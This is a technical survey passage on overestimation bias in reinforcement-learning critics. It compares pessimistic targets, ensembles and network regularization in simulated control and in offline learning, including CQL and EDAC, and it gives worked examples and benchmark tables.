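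Suppose one critic's atoms are 38, 46, 54 and 62, and another's are 40, 50, 60 and 90. The critics' averages are 50 and 60, and the average of all eight atoms is 55. Discarding the highest atom lowers this to 50, and discarding the two highest lowers it to 48. With more atoms, each discard lowers the average by less. The paper reports that truncation allowed precise control of overestimation and that using several critics improved scores further. But *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that performance is sensitive to the number of discarded atoms, and that the best number differs between tasks.

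Truncation also penalizes real randomness. If an action returns 0 or 100 with equal probability, critics that have learned this distribution exactly might predict atoms of 0, 0, 100 and 100. Discarding the highest quarter lowers the value from 50 to 33, although the original estimate was correct. The method therefore makes the learner avoid risk as well as uncertainty.

### Adjusting the dial during training

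Moskovitz and colleagues compared an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same algorithm. The optimistic one did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper, which agrees with the TD3 results. They concluded that the learner should choose its own degree of pessimism.

Their algorithm, *tactical optimism and pessimism* (TOP), treats this choice as a bandit problem whose options are different values of $\beta$. The feedback for each choice is the change in return from one episode to the next. TOP's critics also predict distributions, but the penalty depends only on the disagreement between two critics, so it does not directly penalize randomness in the task. TOP outperformed methods with a fixed degree of optimism on several control tasks and set new records on tasks where the learner sees only camera images.

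*Generalized pessimism learning* (GPL), from *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adjusts $\beta$ to make the values accurate rather than to raise the return. After each step, it estimates the bias in the critic's targets, then increases the penalty if they appear too high and reduces it if they appear too low. GPL therefore gets feedback much more often than TOP, which gets it only at the end of an episode.

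A later version of the paper, *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that SAC with GPL reached a return of 5,000 on Humanoid in fewer than 100,000 steps, more than nine times faster than regular SAC. However, an average bias of zero does not guarantee the best policy, because, as the small grid problem showed, the accuracy of a learner's values does not reliably indicate the quality of its decisions.

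### Critics that estimate their own uncertainty

Recent methods try to set the penalty separately for each state or action, often without a large ensemble. Özalp's *stochastic actor-critic* uses a single critic that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every action. The standard deviation reflects variation in the training targets caused by random rewards, random transitions and the changing actor. Both the target and the actor's objective use $\mu - \beta\sigma$. Özalp argues that a lack of data should not lower an action's score, because a learner needs to explore unfamiliar actions. Ensemble methods tend to penalize unfamiliar actions, because their critics usually disagree most where data are scarce.

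Özalp tested five values of $\beta$ on nine tasks, with five runs each. The final scores on three of them show how much the best setting varies:

| β | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |

Scores were again highest without pessimism on HalfCheetah and with a lot of it on Hopper. The critic's errors help explain the pattern. Its values tended to be too high where a low $\beta$ gave poor scores, and too low where a high $\beta$ did.

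With the best $\beta$ for each task, Özalp's method beat a version that used the minimum of two such critics on eight of the nine tasks. This comparison favours the new method, because the minimum has no equivalent setting to tune. With one value of $\beta$ for all nine tasks and the same network settings as in the table, Özalp's method would have won on at most five. Against SAC and another strong algorithm that also uses the minimum, even the tuned version had the highest score on only four tasks.

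The method also makes the actor avoid risk. In a navigation task with a danger zone between the start and the goal, actors trained with a higher $\beta$ tended to go around the zone instead of through it. The experiment was an illustration, with a single run for each $\beta$.

*Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (Hwang and Hong, 2025) lowers the target without measuring disagreement. A second network learns a low *expectile* of the critic's values in each state, a kind of average weighted towards the lowest values. The target mixes this expectile with the usual estimate. If the estimate is 50, the low expectile is 30 and the second network has a weight of 10%, the target value is 48. Hwang and Hong report that their method performs better and more stably than the corresponding standard algorithms. However, the size of the reduction depends on how much the estimated values differ between actions,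 which is not the same as how uncertain they are. If an action's alternatives are poor, the method lowers its value even when that value is known exactly.

In *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the penalty random. The algorithm multiplies the predicted deviation by a new random number each time, so the penalty on an uncertain action is sometimes small and the action can still be chosen. The algorithm also gives samples with uncertain values less weight when training the critics. With the same settings on six tasks and ten runs per task, its average return was 5,792, compared with 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. The penalty explains only part of this improvement, because removing the sample weighting notably reduced performance on Walker2d.

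Gao and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can reverse the correct choice, but their numerical example does not show this. Two actions are worth 1 and 2, their estimates are 1.01 and 2.10, and their penalties are 0.01 and 0.50. Subtracting the penalties leaves 1.00 and 1.60, so the better action still ranks higher. Its penalty would have to exceed 1.10 to reverse the choice.

One of their experiments complicates the apparent rule that Hopper needs pessimism. They added random bonuses averaging 1 to the reward once every 50 steps during training. SAC then did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant but better on Hopper, which they attribute to overestimation encouraging exploration. The right amount of pessimism may therefore depend on the algorithm and the source of the error as well as the task.

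*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the penalty and the choice of action. The method ranks several possible next actions by the average of two critics minus a multiple of the gap between them. A third critic then helps choose among the leading candidates and checks the winner's value. The checked value cannot exceed the first two critics' average, and the algorithm gives it less weight in the target when the critics disagree.

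Zou and colleagues added this procedure to SAC, TD3 and a newer algorithm called TD7. Adding it produced the highest average return in all 12 combinations of algorithm and task. On Ant, TD3's return rose from 4,306 to 6,366. But each figure comes from only three runs, and some of the margins over rival methods are tiny, such as 8,512 against 8,487 for TD7 on Ant. Replacing the penalized ranking and its adaptive shortlist with a simpler rule reduced returns by 4.4% on average.

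They also acknowledge that disagreement cannot reveal an error that both ranking critics share. Their algorithm adds a fixed minimum to the uncertainty when it decides how many candidates to keep. This makes it rely less on a ranking when the critics agree, but the minimum is the same for every action, so it cannot identify which action both critics overrate.

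## Simulated control: replacing pessimism with better-regularized critics

Taking the lower of two estimates compensates for the critics' errors by lowering the values, but it leaves the errors in place. The alternative is to constrain the critic networks so that they make smaller errors. This is called *regularization*, and most of the techniques are general ones that were not designed for reinforcement learning. Several studies since 2024 have found that agents with well-regularized critics do better without taking the minimum.

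### Sixty-four agents on fourteen tasks

The broadest comparison is by Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They started from SAC and added techniques from three groups:

- *Critic regularization* controls how pessimistic the values are. The options were clipped double Q-learning, TOP and GPL.
- *Network regularization* constrains the network's weights or internal signals. The options were layer normalization, which rescales the signals, spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.
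- *Plasticity regularization* preserves the network's ability to keep learning. The options were resetting all the parameters from time to time, a different activation function and a different optimizer.

Each agent used one technique or none from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. Nauman and colleagues trained every design ten times on each of 14 tasks, once with few updates per simulator step and once with many, for a total of nearly 18,000 training runs. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and consist mostly of walking and running, including two with a simulated dog. The other seven came from the MetaWorld benchmark, in which a robot arm handles objects.

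To judge a technique, they averaged the results of all the designs that contained it. Layer normalization, for example, appears in 16 designs, which cover every combination of choices from the other two groups. A high average means that the technique works well alongside many others. But an average can hide interactions, because a technique that helps plain agents and harms regularized ones may appear to have no effect. So they also tested each technique alone and compared pairs of techniques, averaging over the third group.

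On both benchmarks, agents without critic regularization generally did better than agents with it. The difference was clearest in agents that used network or plasticity regularization, where adding pessimism often lowered the score. GPL was the least reliable technique on both benchmarks.

Nauman and colleagues found that layer normalization and spectral normalization each reduced overestimation more than the three pessimistic methods designed to reduce it. Resets were also very effective, although their purpose is to restore the network's ability to learn.

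The results had several exceptions. TOP did well on the Control Suite. Layer normalization was essential for the dog tasks and among the best techniques for the other Control Suite tasks, but it did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked better. Clipped double Q-learning helped on some of the walking and running tasks but substantially lowered scores on MetaWorld.

The type of robot doesn't determine whether pessimism helps either. Hopper is one of the MuJoCo tasks on which pessimism had helped most. But on Hopper Hop, a Control Suite task that also has a one-legged robot, clipping did harm that no additional regularization could undo.

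Except in the dog tasks, overestimation correlated more strongly with low returns than any other measurement did on both benchmarks. This seems to favour pessimism, but a critic that is failing for another reason may overestimate as a side effect, and subtracting a margin from its values does not fix the underlying problem. In the dog tasks, where overestimation was highest, the size of the critic's gradients predicted returns better. Nauman and colleagues suggest that overestimation becomes a good predictor only once an agent has overcome more basic problems of this kind.

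### How layer normalization limits a critic's values

A critic network turns the state and action into a list of $d$ numbers, its *features*, and computes the value from them in a final layer. Layer normalization subtracts the features' mean $\bar h$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_h$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h - \bar h}{\sigma_h}.$$

The squares of the resulting numbers average 1, so the list, treated as a vector, always has length $\sqrt d$. If the final layer has weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, then

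$$|Q(s,a)| = |\,w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h) + b\,| \;\le\; \|w\|\sqrt{d} + |b|.$$

The limit applies to every possible input, including actions that the critic has never encountered. (Practical versions also learn a scale and an offset for each feature, which change the limit but do not remove it.)

Suppose a critic has four features, with final weights of 30, −10, 10 and 10 and no added constant. A familiar action produces the features 2, 0, 1 and 1, and an unfamiliar one produces features ten times as large, 20, 0, 10 and 10. Without normalization, the critic values the first action at 80 and the second at 800. With normalization, both sets of features become 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0, so the critic values both actions at 57. The formula gives a limit of 69 for this critic, but its true maximum is 57 because the normalized features must also sum to zero.

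Without normalization, a critic's value estimate can keep rising linearly as the input moves away from the training data. An actor that follows the critic's slope will move in that direction, and bootstrapping then carries the inflated estimate into the targets for earlier states. Normalization limits how high a given critic's estimates can rise.

The limit applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar actions, so it is not a form of pessimism. In the regret bound by Buckman and colleagues, it would restrict the largest overestimate without deliberately lowering the estimates of good options. But the critic could still value an unfamiliar action worth 10 at 57. The limit also rises if training enlarges the weights, which is why many designs combine normalization with weight decay or fix the length of the weight vectors.

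### BRO averages its critics

Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, built an agent called BRO on these findings. BRO is a version of SAC whose critic network has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number. It uses layer normalization, weight decay and resets, and makes ten updates per simulator step. Its targets are neutral rather than pessimistic because they use the average of the critics' estimates instead of the minimum. A second actor, which only gathers data, follows an optimistic estimate.

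The researchers then changed one component at a time, with ten runs per task for each version. The three most damaging changes were restoring the minimum, shrinking the critic to the standard size, and making only one update per step. Each hurt performance more than removing the optimistic second actor, which lowered it by around 10%. The gains from averaging and optimistic exploration were largest early in training and for smaller critics.

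Another test compared three critic networks on the dog tasks. All the agents used BRO's other components, including the average:

| Critic network | Final return | Average value during training |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalization | 763.5 | 58 |
| Network with spectral normalization | 73.5 | 154 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 |

Returns on these tasks cannot exceed 1,000, so the plain network's values were far too high. Its agent still scored higher than the one with spectral normalization, whose values were much lower. The comparison shows that averaging can fail badly with a plain network, but it doesn't show that taking the minimum would have fixed the problem.

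BRO's network was not enough by itself. When the researchers put it into standard SAC, which takes the minimum of two critics' estimates, the agent performed poorly. They attribute this to the missing weight decay, resets and optimism.

### Where the minimum still wins

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result in *FastTD3*, a version of TD3 that trains humanoid robots in many simulations at once, typically between 128 and 4,096. Its networks have no layer normalization. The minimum generally did better than the average, although the researchers recommend choosing between them for each task. Each learning curve averages only three runs.

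Michal Nauman, the lead author of the two earlier studies, is also an author of this one. The paper presents the result as a difference between networks with and without layer normalization. The FastTD3 team had tried layer normalization along with other network changes, but this slowed training without a significant gain. They suggest that the varied data from parallel simulations already kept training stable.

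Seven months later, the same lead researchers changed their recommendation. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained robots with all their joints active, on rough ground and with random pushes. Layer normalization now helped stabilize training on the more complex tasks, and averaging the critics worked better than taking the minimum. They report this for both FastTD3 and FastSAC, the equivalent version of SAC, but they plot the comparison only for FastSAC on one walking task. They had also changed the exploration noise, the weight decay and the limits on actions, so comparing the two papers does not isolate the effect of normalization.

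The minimum also performed clearly best when Döring and colleagues compared four targets for SAC on five MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each. The other targets were a single critic, two critics in the style of Double Q-learning, and their own adaptive method, which mixes two critics' predictions. Because of this mixing, the test comes close to comparing the minimum with an average. The adaptive method beat the single critic and the Double Q-learning target but was far behind the minimum. Döring and colleagues had expected this, because overestimation is more severe in MuJoCo than in the Atari games they also used. They built on a widely used SAC implementation whose standard networks have no layer normalization.

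### Which rule agents use in 2026

Some leading agents combine heavy regularization with the minimum. One is FlashSAC (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which was tested on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators and outperformed PPO and several strong actor-critic methods. Its critics use batch normalization, which rescales each feature across a batch of examples, and normalize again just before the final layer computes the value. The second normalization keeps unfamiliar inputs from producing arbitrarily large activations. FlashSAC also fixes the length of each weight vector and predicts scaled returns within a fixed range from −5 to 5.

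Despite these limits, FlashSAC takes the minimum of two critics, both in its targets and in the actor's objective. Kim and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that this reduces the effect of optimistic errors. Their main experiments vary the network, the amount of data and the exploration method, but not the rule for combining the critics. FlashSAC's strong results therefore show that the minimum is compatible with a well-regularized critic, but they don't show that it is better than the average.

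In *WarpSAC*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied the rule of taking the minimum of two critics, in experiments based on FlashSAC. They argue that the minimum is most useful when the stored experience covers few actions, and that it can become too pessimistic when parallel simulations supply plenty of varied data. In manipulation tasks with such data, using one critic instead of two saved computation without lowering performance.

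WarpSAC therefore has two versions. The version for limited data keeps the minimum and the fixed weight lengths, and the version for parallel simulation drops both. Compared with FlashSAC, the first raised a measure of average score during training by 4.5% across nine tasks, and the second raised it by 23.1% across 14. On a humanoid box-carrying task, the success rate rose from 19.8% to 96.4%. But both versions also train more often on recent experience, so the gains can't be attributed to the critic rule alone.

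Other recent agents also differ in their rules. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules in two of them, SimbaV2 and BRC, which both use large normalized critics.

| Agent | How it combines its critics |
|---|---|
| BRO | Average |
| BRC | Average of two |
| FastTD3 and FastSAC, with layer normalization | Average of two |
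| SimbaV2 | One critic or the minimum of two, depending on the task |
| FlashSAC | Minimum of two |
| WarpSAC | Minimum of two with limited data, one critic with parallel simulation |

### The same fault or different ones

Most of these results make sense if pessimism and regularization address the same problem, which is that the actor finds actions whose values the critics overestimate. Unregularized critics overestimate many actions, so taking the minimum across critics helps. Good regularization removes some of these overestimates, but the minimum still lowers the value wherever the critics disagree.

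Even a small remaining disagreement between the critics can then cause a large underestimate. Suppose two critics are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the actor no longer exploits those errors. Taking the minimum lowers each backup by about 0.056 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same effect at every state, this accumulates to an underestimate of about 5.6. If the underestimate varies between actions, it can also make the agent less likely to try good ones.

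Wu and colleagues' explanation, that the right rule depends on the amount of data, fits less well. Agents can be compared by how often they reuse each simulator step, which is the number of updates per step multiplied by the number of examples in each update. FlashSAC uses each step about four times with parallel simulation and 512 times with a single simulator, while BRO uses each step about 1,280 times. If heavy reuse of limited data made the minimum necessary, BRO should need it most, but it did better with the average. FastTD3 had plentiful parallel data and generally did better with the minimum. Differences in normalization account for both results.

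However, a limit on the critic's values cannot be the whole explanation, because FastTD3's critics also predict returns within a fixed range, and taking the minimum of the two still helped. Layer normalization also keeps the network's activations and gradients at a manageable size, which may be part of why it works.

Zhuang and colleagues tested a different form of regularization, in which they froze a critic's random initial weights and trained only a restricted correction to them. In a small test problem, this restriction increased the error when the critic learned directly from the true values but reduced it when the critic bootstrapped from old data. At least some of the benefit of regularization may therefore be specific to bootstrapping, and that part would not carry over to a judge that learns from correct labels.

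The case for replacing pessimism is still incomplete. The 64-design comparison is the only one of these studies that systematically combines several kinds of pessimism with several kinds of regularization, and its results depended on the task. It also tests only SAC, using joint positions and similar measurements from the robots as input rather than camera images. The other studies differ in their algorithms, robots and tuning as well as their networks.

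All of these agents also keep acting in a simulator that returns the true reward, which is a safeguard that does not depend on the network. If a normalized critic values an action at 57 when it is worth 10, the actor will probably try it, and the poor outcomes will enter the training data. Bootstrapping can delay the correction, but new evidence keeps arriving. A judge that has finished training gets no such evidence, so it will keep scoring the action at 57 however often the actor chooses it.

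## Learning from fixed datasets

A critic that learns from a fixed dataset has almost the same limitation as a judge that has finished training. The critic keeps learning, but it gets no new outcomes that could show that a value is too high. Developers accept this limitation when letting an untrained program experiment would be expensive or dangerous, as in driving or medicine.

Overestimation starts in the bootstrapped target, which uses the critic's value for the action the current actor would take in the next state. The dataset may contain no similar action, so the critic must extrapolate, and the actor moves towards actions whose extrapolated values are too high. The critic's training error is measured only on recorded actions, so it can fall to zero while these overestimates remain.

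### Two agents, one dataset

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, demonstrated this failure on Hopper. They trained DDPG agents that never acted in the simulator, using three kinds of data:

- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps of training, with strong exploration noise to make the data varied.
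- **Concurrent:** the experience of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time. Both agents trained on the same growing store, but only one of them chose the actions.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from a fully trained agent.

The concurrent test is the most informative, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The agent that did not act still performed much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. When the acting agent tried actions it had overrated, the results corrected its estimates, but they corrected the other agent's overestimates only if both agents happened to overrate the same actions.

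The failure occurred even with good data. When trained on the expert's data, the offline agent soon switched to actions that the expert never took, because its critic assigned them higher values. The value estimates were also unstable with the varied data in the final buffer.

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), which limits the actor to actions like those in the data. A generative model proposes several such actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the program takes the one with the highest value. BCQ is imitation when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

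When values are stored in a table and the task is deterministic, the constrained learner provably does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, from any recorded state. Without randomness, one record of a transition is enough to know its outcome, so a policy that uses only recorded transitions has no extrapolated values. In the simulated tasks, BCQ was the only method that always matched or beat the data-collecting policy, although plain imitation did better on the expert data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also found that existing algorithms did worse than the data-collecting policy in Atari games, and that a version of BCQ outperformed those algorithms.

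### Conservative Q-Learning, term by term

BCQ restricts the actor. *Conservative Q-Learning*, or CQL, instead changes how the critic learns, and then lets the actor maximize the critic's values without a constraint. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

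averaged over recorded states.

- The squared term is the usual *Bellman error*, the gap between the critic's estimate and its bootstrapped target $y$.
- The expectation over $\pi$ is a penalty on the values of actions that the actor would choose.
- The expectation over the data, with its minus sign, is a credit for the values of recorded actions.

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and the credit. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

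$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the actor chooses each half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the update lowers B's value by 4 and raises A's by 0.44. Averaged over the actor's choices, the value falls by 1.78. This average reduction is zero if the actor chooses actions with the same frequencies as the data, and positive otherwise. Without the credit, the update would lower B's value by 5 and A's by 0.56, for an average reduction of 2.78.

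Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for each version. Without the credit, if $\alpha$ is large enough to cover the sampling error, the learned value of every action in every recorded state is very probably no higher than its true value. With the credit, this holds only for the average value over the actor's actions in each state, so single actions such as A may be overrated. The weaker guarantee still ensures that the policy is worth at least as much as the critic predicts, and the version with the credit underestimates values less.

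The proofs assume that every action occurs in the data for every recorded state, which is impossible in a finite dataset of continuous actions. For an action that never occurs, the ratio in the formula is infinite, and a critic that stores values in a table would lower that action's value without limit. A neural network's value for the action depends on how the network generalizes. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear critics and to a simplified model of neural networks, but not to deep networks in general. The guarantee for a changing actor also requires the actor to change slowly.

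They therefore checked the values in experiments with three Hopper datasets, using a variant that penalizes a soft maximum over all actions instead of the actor's average. These are the differences between the estimated and true values:

| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the credit | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +3.7 million | +24,000 |
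| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +15 million | +2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |

The minimum of two critics, which often works well in a simulator, does almost nothing here.

The datasets come from D4RL, a benchmark that scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. A "medium" dataset comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert. On Hopper's medium dataset, SAC scored 0.8, imitation 29.0 and CQL 58.0. CQL's largest advantage was on datasets that mix good and bad behaviour. With a mixture of random and expert data on Hopper, it scored 110.5, and no other method exceeded 11.1. On data from a single policy, it was at most slightly better than the best earlier methods.

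CQL also made some progress on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal of a maze. It scored about 15 on the two largest mazes, where every other method in the comparison scored 0. But imitation beat it 56.9 to 39.2 on one robotic-hand task. In Atari games, CQL was far ahead with 1% of the available data, but with 10% it lost to a less cautious method in two of five games.

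### Five hundred critics

In Kumar and colleagues' test, the estimates were still far too high with twenty critics. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found that adding more critics can be enough to solve the problem. Their method, SAC-N, is SAC with $N$ critics instead of two, and it uses the lowest estimate in both the target and the actor's objective. On Hopper's medium dataset, SAC-N needed 500 critics and scored 100.3, compared with 61.9 for CQL when they reran it.

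The lowest of $N$ estimates falls as $N$ grows for the same reason that the highest rises in the optimizer's curse. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest one averages $m - c_N\sigma$:

| Number of critics $N$ | 2 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_N$ | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.04 |

Going from ten critics to 500 only doubles the margin. The margin is useful because $\sigma$ differs between actions. On HalfCheetah with ten critics, An and colleagues found that taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions. The difference grew with the number of critics.

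They traced the need for so many critics to the similarity of the critics' slopes. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 50, and their values rise by 10 and 12 per unit of extra force. With 0.5 units more force, their estimates are 55 and 56. The minimum is only 0.5 below the average, so it gives almost no protection if both critics are wrong. If the slopes were 10 and −10, the estimates would be 55 and 45. The minimum would then be below the recorded action's value of 50, and the actor would stay at the recorded action.

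In general, if the critics agree on a recorded action $a$, the variance of their estimates after a short step of length $k$ in direction $w$ is approximately

$$k^2\,\mathrm{Var}_j\big(w\cdot\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big).$$

When the critics' slopes nearly coincide, this variance is tiny in some direction. An and colleagues' second method, *ensemble-diversified actor-critic* (EDAC), therefore adds a training term that penalizes pairs of critics for having similar slopes at recorded actions. With it, fewer than 50 critics were enough on every Hopper dataset. EDAC also trained faster than CQL, taking 31 seconds per thousand updates compared with CQL's 38.

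The average scores over 18 datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with four runs each, were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC with two critics | 16.2 |
| Imitation | 49.9 |
| CQL, rerun | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

Both ensemble methods chose actions further from the data than CQL did. This helps when the data come from a mediocre policy, because the learner has to leave the recorded behaviour to improve on it. The extra critics were not always necessary. Ordinary SAC had the highest score, 86.8, on the full training history of a HalfCheetah agent, which covers a wide range of behaviour.

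EDAC's training term makes its critics disagree near the data whether or not the true value is in doubt, so part of the penalty is for leaving the data. EDAC's success therefore does not show that the critics' disagreement indicates where they are wrong. SAC-N, which lacks this term, scored 9.5 on a dataset of only 5,000 steps in which people control a robotic hand to align a pen, below imitation at 25.8 and EDAC at 52.1.

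SAC-N may also be hard to reproduce. A benchmark table in *GEM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its score on Hopper's medium dataset as 40.8 instead of 100.3, while EDAC's score is almost unchanged at 101.7. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably.

### When critics share a pessimistic target

SAC-N and EDAC, like TD3, train all their critics towards one target that contains the pessimistic estimate. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that sharing this target can defeat the purpose of the ensemble. In their alternative, each critic bootstraps only from its own estimates. Pessimism enters through the actor, which maximizes the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

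Separate and shared targets differ in how they carry uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones. If each critic has its own target, differences between the critics' estimates at the end of a trajectory also lead to differences at its beginning. A shared target replaces those estimates with a single reduced value, so only the reduction reaches earlier states.

Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed this for extremely wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically similar to linear regression. Let $e_j$ be one critic's random deviation at the $j$-th recorded next step, and let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of $e_j$ across critics. Let $b_j$ be the weight with which that step's value enters a given estimate after many backups. The penalties are then

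$$\text{shared: } \sum_j b_j\,\sigma_j, \qquad\qquad \text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j b_j\,e_j\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

The penalty with independent targets is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative, but the penalty with shared targets can be, because some of the weights may be negative. Learning a lower value for one action may raise the network's value for another.

Suppose there are two next steps, with weights of 1 and −0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 3. The shared penalty is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which is a bonus for uncertainty. With independent targets and uncorrelated deviations, the penalty is $\sqrt{1 + 2.25}$, or about 1.8.

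When all the weights are positive, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one and can be far larger. For example, ten uncorrelated deviations, each with weight 1 and standard deviation 1, give a shared penalty of 10 and an independent penalty of about 3.2. Sharing a target can therefore make a critic too optimistic about some actions and too pessimistic about others.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether bonuses occur by generating 1,000 small random problems, each with a linear critic and 25 recorded steps. They discarded the problems in which the values would diverge. In 221 of the remaining problems, the penalty became a bonus for at least one recorded next step. The sign can therefore flip in ordinary-looking data, but the test included no actor that could exploit the bonuses.

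The benchmark results are stronger evidence. Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm, *model standard-deviation gradients* (MSG), uses independent targets. On the largest mazes it did much better than CQL and *implicit Q-learning*, a method whose critic learns only from recorded actions:

| Method | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 39.6 | 47.5 |
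| MSG, 4 critics | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| MSG, 64 critics | 72.6 | 71.4 |

Changing two lines of code to give the critics a shared target made the agents fail completely on the AntMaze tasks, with both four and 64 critics. On the simpler walking and running tasks, the shared minimum of four critics did as well as MSG, but with 64 critics its performance dropped sharply on seven of 12 datasets.

That drop may have occurred because 64 critics were too many for several of the datasets. SAC-N, which did well on the same robots, needed five or fewer on some datasets and 500 on another. The mazes require the learner to join pieces of different recorded paths over a long distance, so errors in the penalty have more steps to accumulate.

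Independent targets were not always enough. MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations, depending on the task, and often added a CQL-style penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this penalty could be necessary when the data came only from an expert. Such data contain no bad actions, so the critics cannot learn from them how quickly the value falls as actions depart from the expert's. Training with 64 separate critics also ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles that share parts of one network need less computation, but they were unreliable in the mazes.

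### Designing proteins and robots

In all of these tasks, bootstrapping magnifies the errors that the actor exploits. Design problems involve one choice and one outcome, so they show the exploitation without the bootstrapping. For example, an engineer might use records of 21,000 superconducting materials to train a model that predicts the temperature at which a material works, then search for the material with the highest prediction. The model's training targets are measured temperatures rather than estimates.

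Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, showed that the search can still fail badly. One task was to design the body of a four-legged robot. They trained an ordinary model and adjusted designs by gradient ascent on its predictions. The best of the 128 resulting designs scored 0.293, while the best design in the data scored 0.565.

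Their remedy, the *conservative objective model*, applies CQL's idea to a single prediction:

1. Start from designs in the data and take 50 gradient steps uphill on the current model, to find designs that it may overrate.
2. Train the model to fit the recorded outcomes, while lowering its predictions for the designs found in step 1 and raising its predictions for recorded designs.
3. After training, start from the best recorded design and take 50 uphill steps on the finished model.

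The final search takes the same number of steps as the search used in training, so it stays in the region where the model was trained to give conservative estimates. Trabucco and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about the network and with a strong enough penalty, the model does not, on average, overestimate the designs found this way. The guarantee does not cover an optimizer that searches further or uses a different method.

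They tested seven tasks, which also included proteins, DNA sequences and the 5,126 weights of a Hopper controller. These are the average normalized scores of four methods that all use gradient ascent:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single ordinary model | 0.750 |
| Lowest prediction of an ensemble | 0.829 |
| Average prediction of an ensemble | 0.852 |
| Conservative objective model | 0.985 |

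Pessimism can therefore help even without bootstrapping, but its form matters. Taking the lowest prediction of an ensemble did slightly worse than taking the average. The conservative model's training procedure searches for overrated designs and directly lowers the model's predictions for them, so it does not depend on disagreement between models to detect them.

The advantage also varied between tasks. When the task was to design a short DNA sequence that binds to a protein, the ordinary model's best design scored 0.977 and the conservative model's scored 0.945. The evaluation also scores each method only by the best of its 128 designs, so a method could propose 127 overrated designs and still score well. That would not be acceptable for a robot that has to act on every choice.

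### What limits offline learners now

Once a method controls overestimation, a better way of extracting the policy from the critic may help more than a more accurate critic. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained critics with three methods and extracted a policy from each critic in three ways. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, across eight environments and 15,488 runs. The extraction method often mattered more than the critic's training method. The clearest exception was the large AntMaze task, where rewards are rare and value estimates have to propagate back over many steps.

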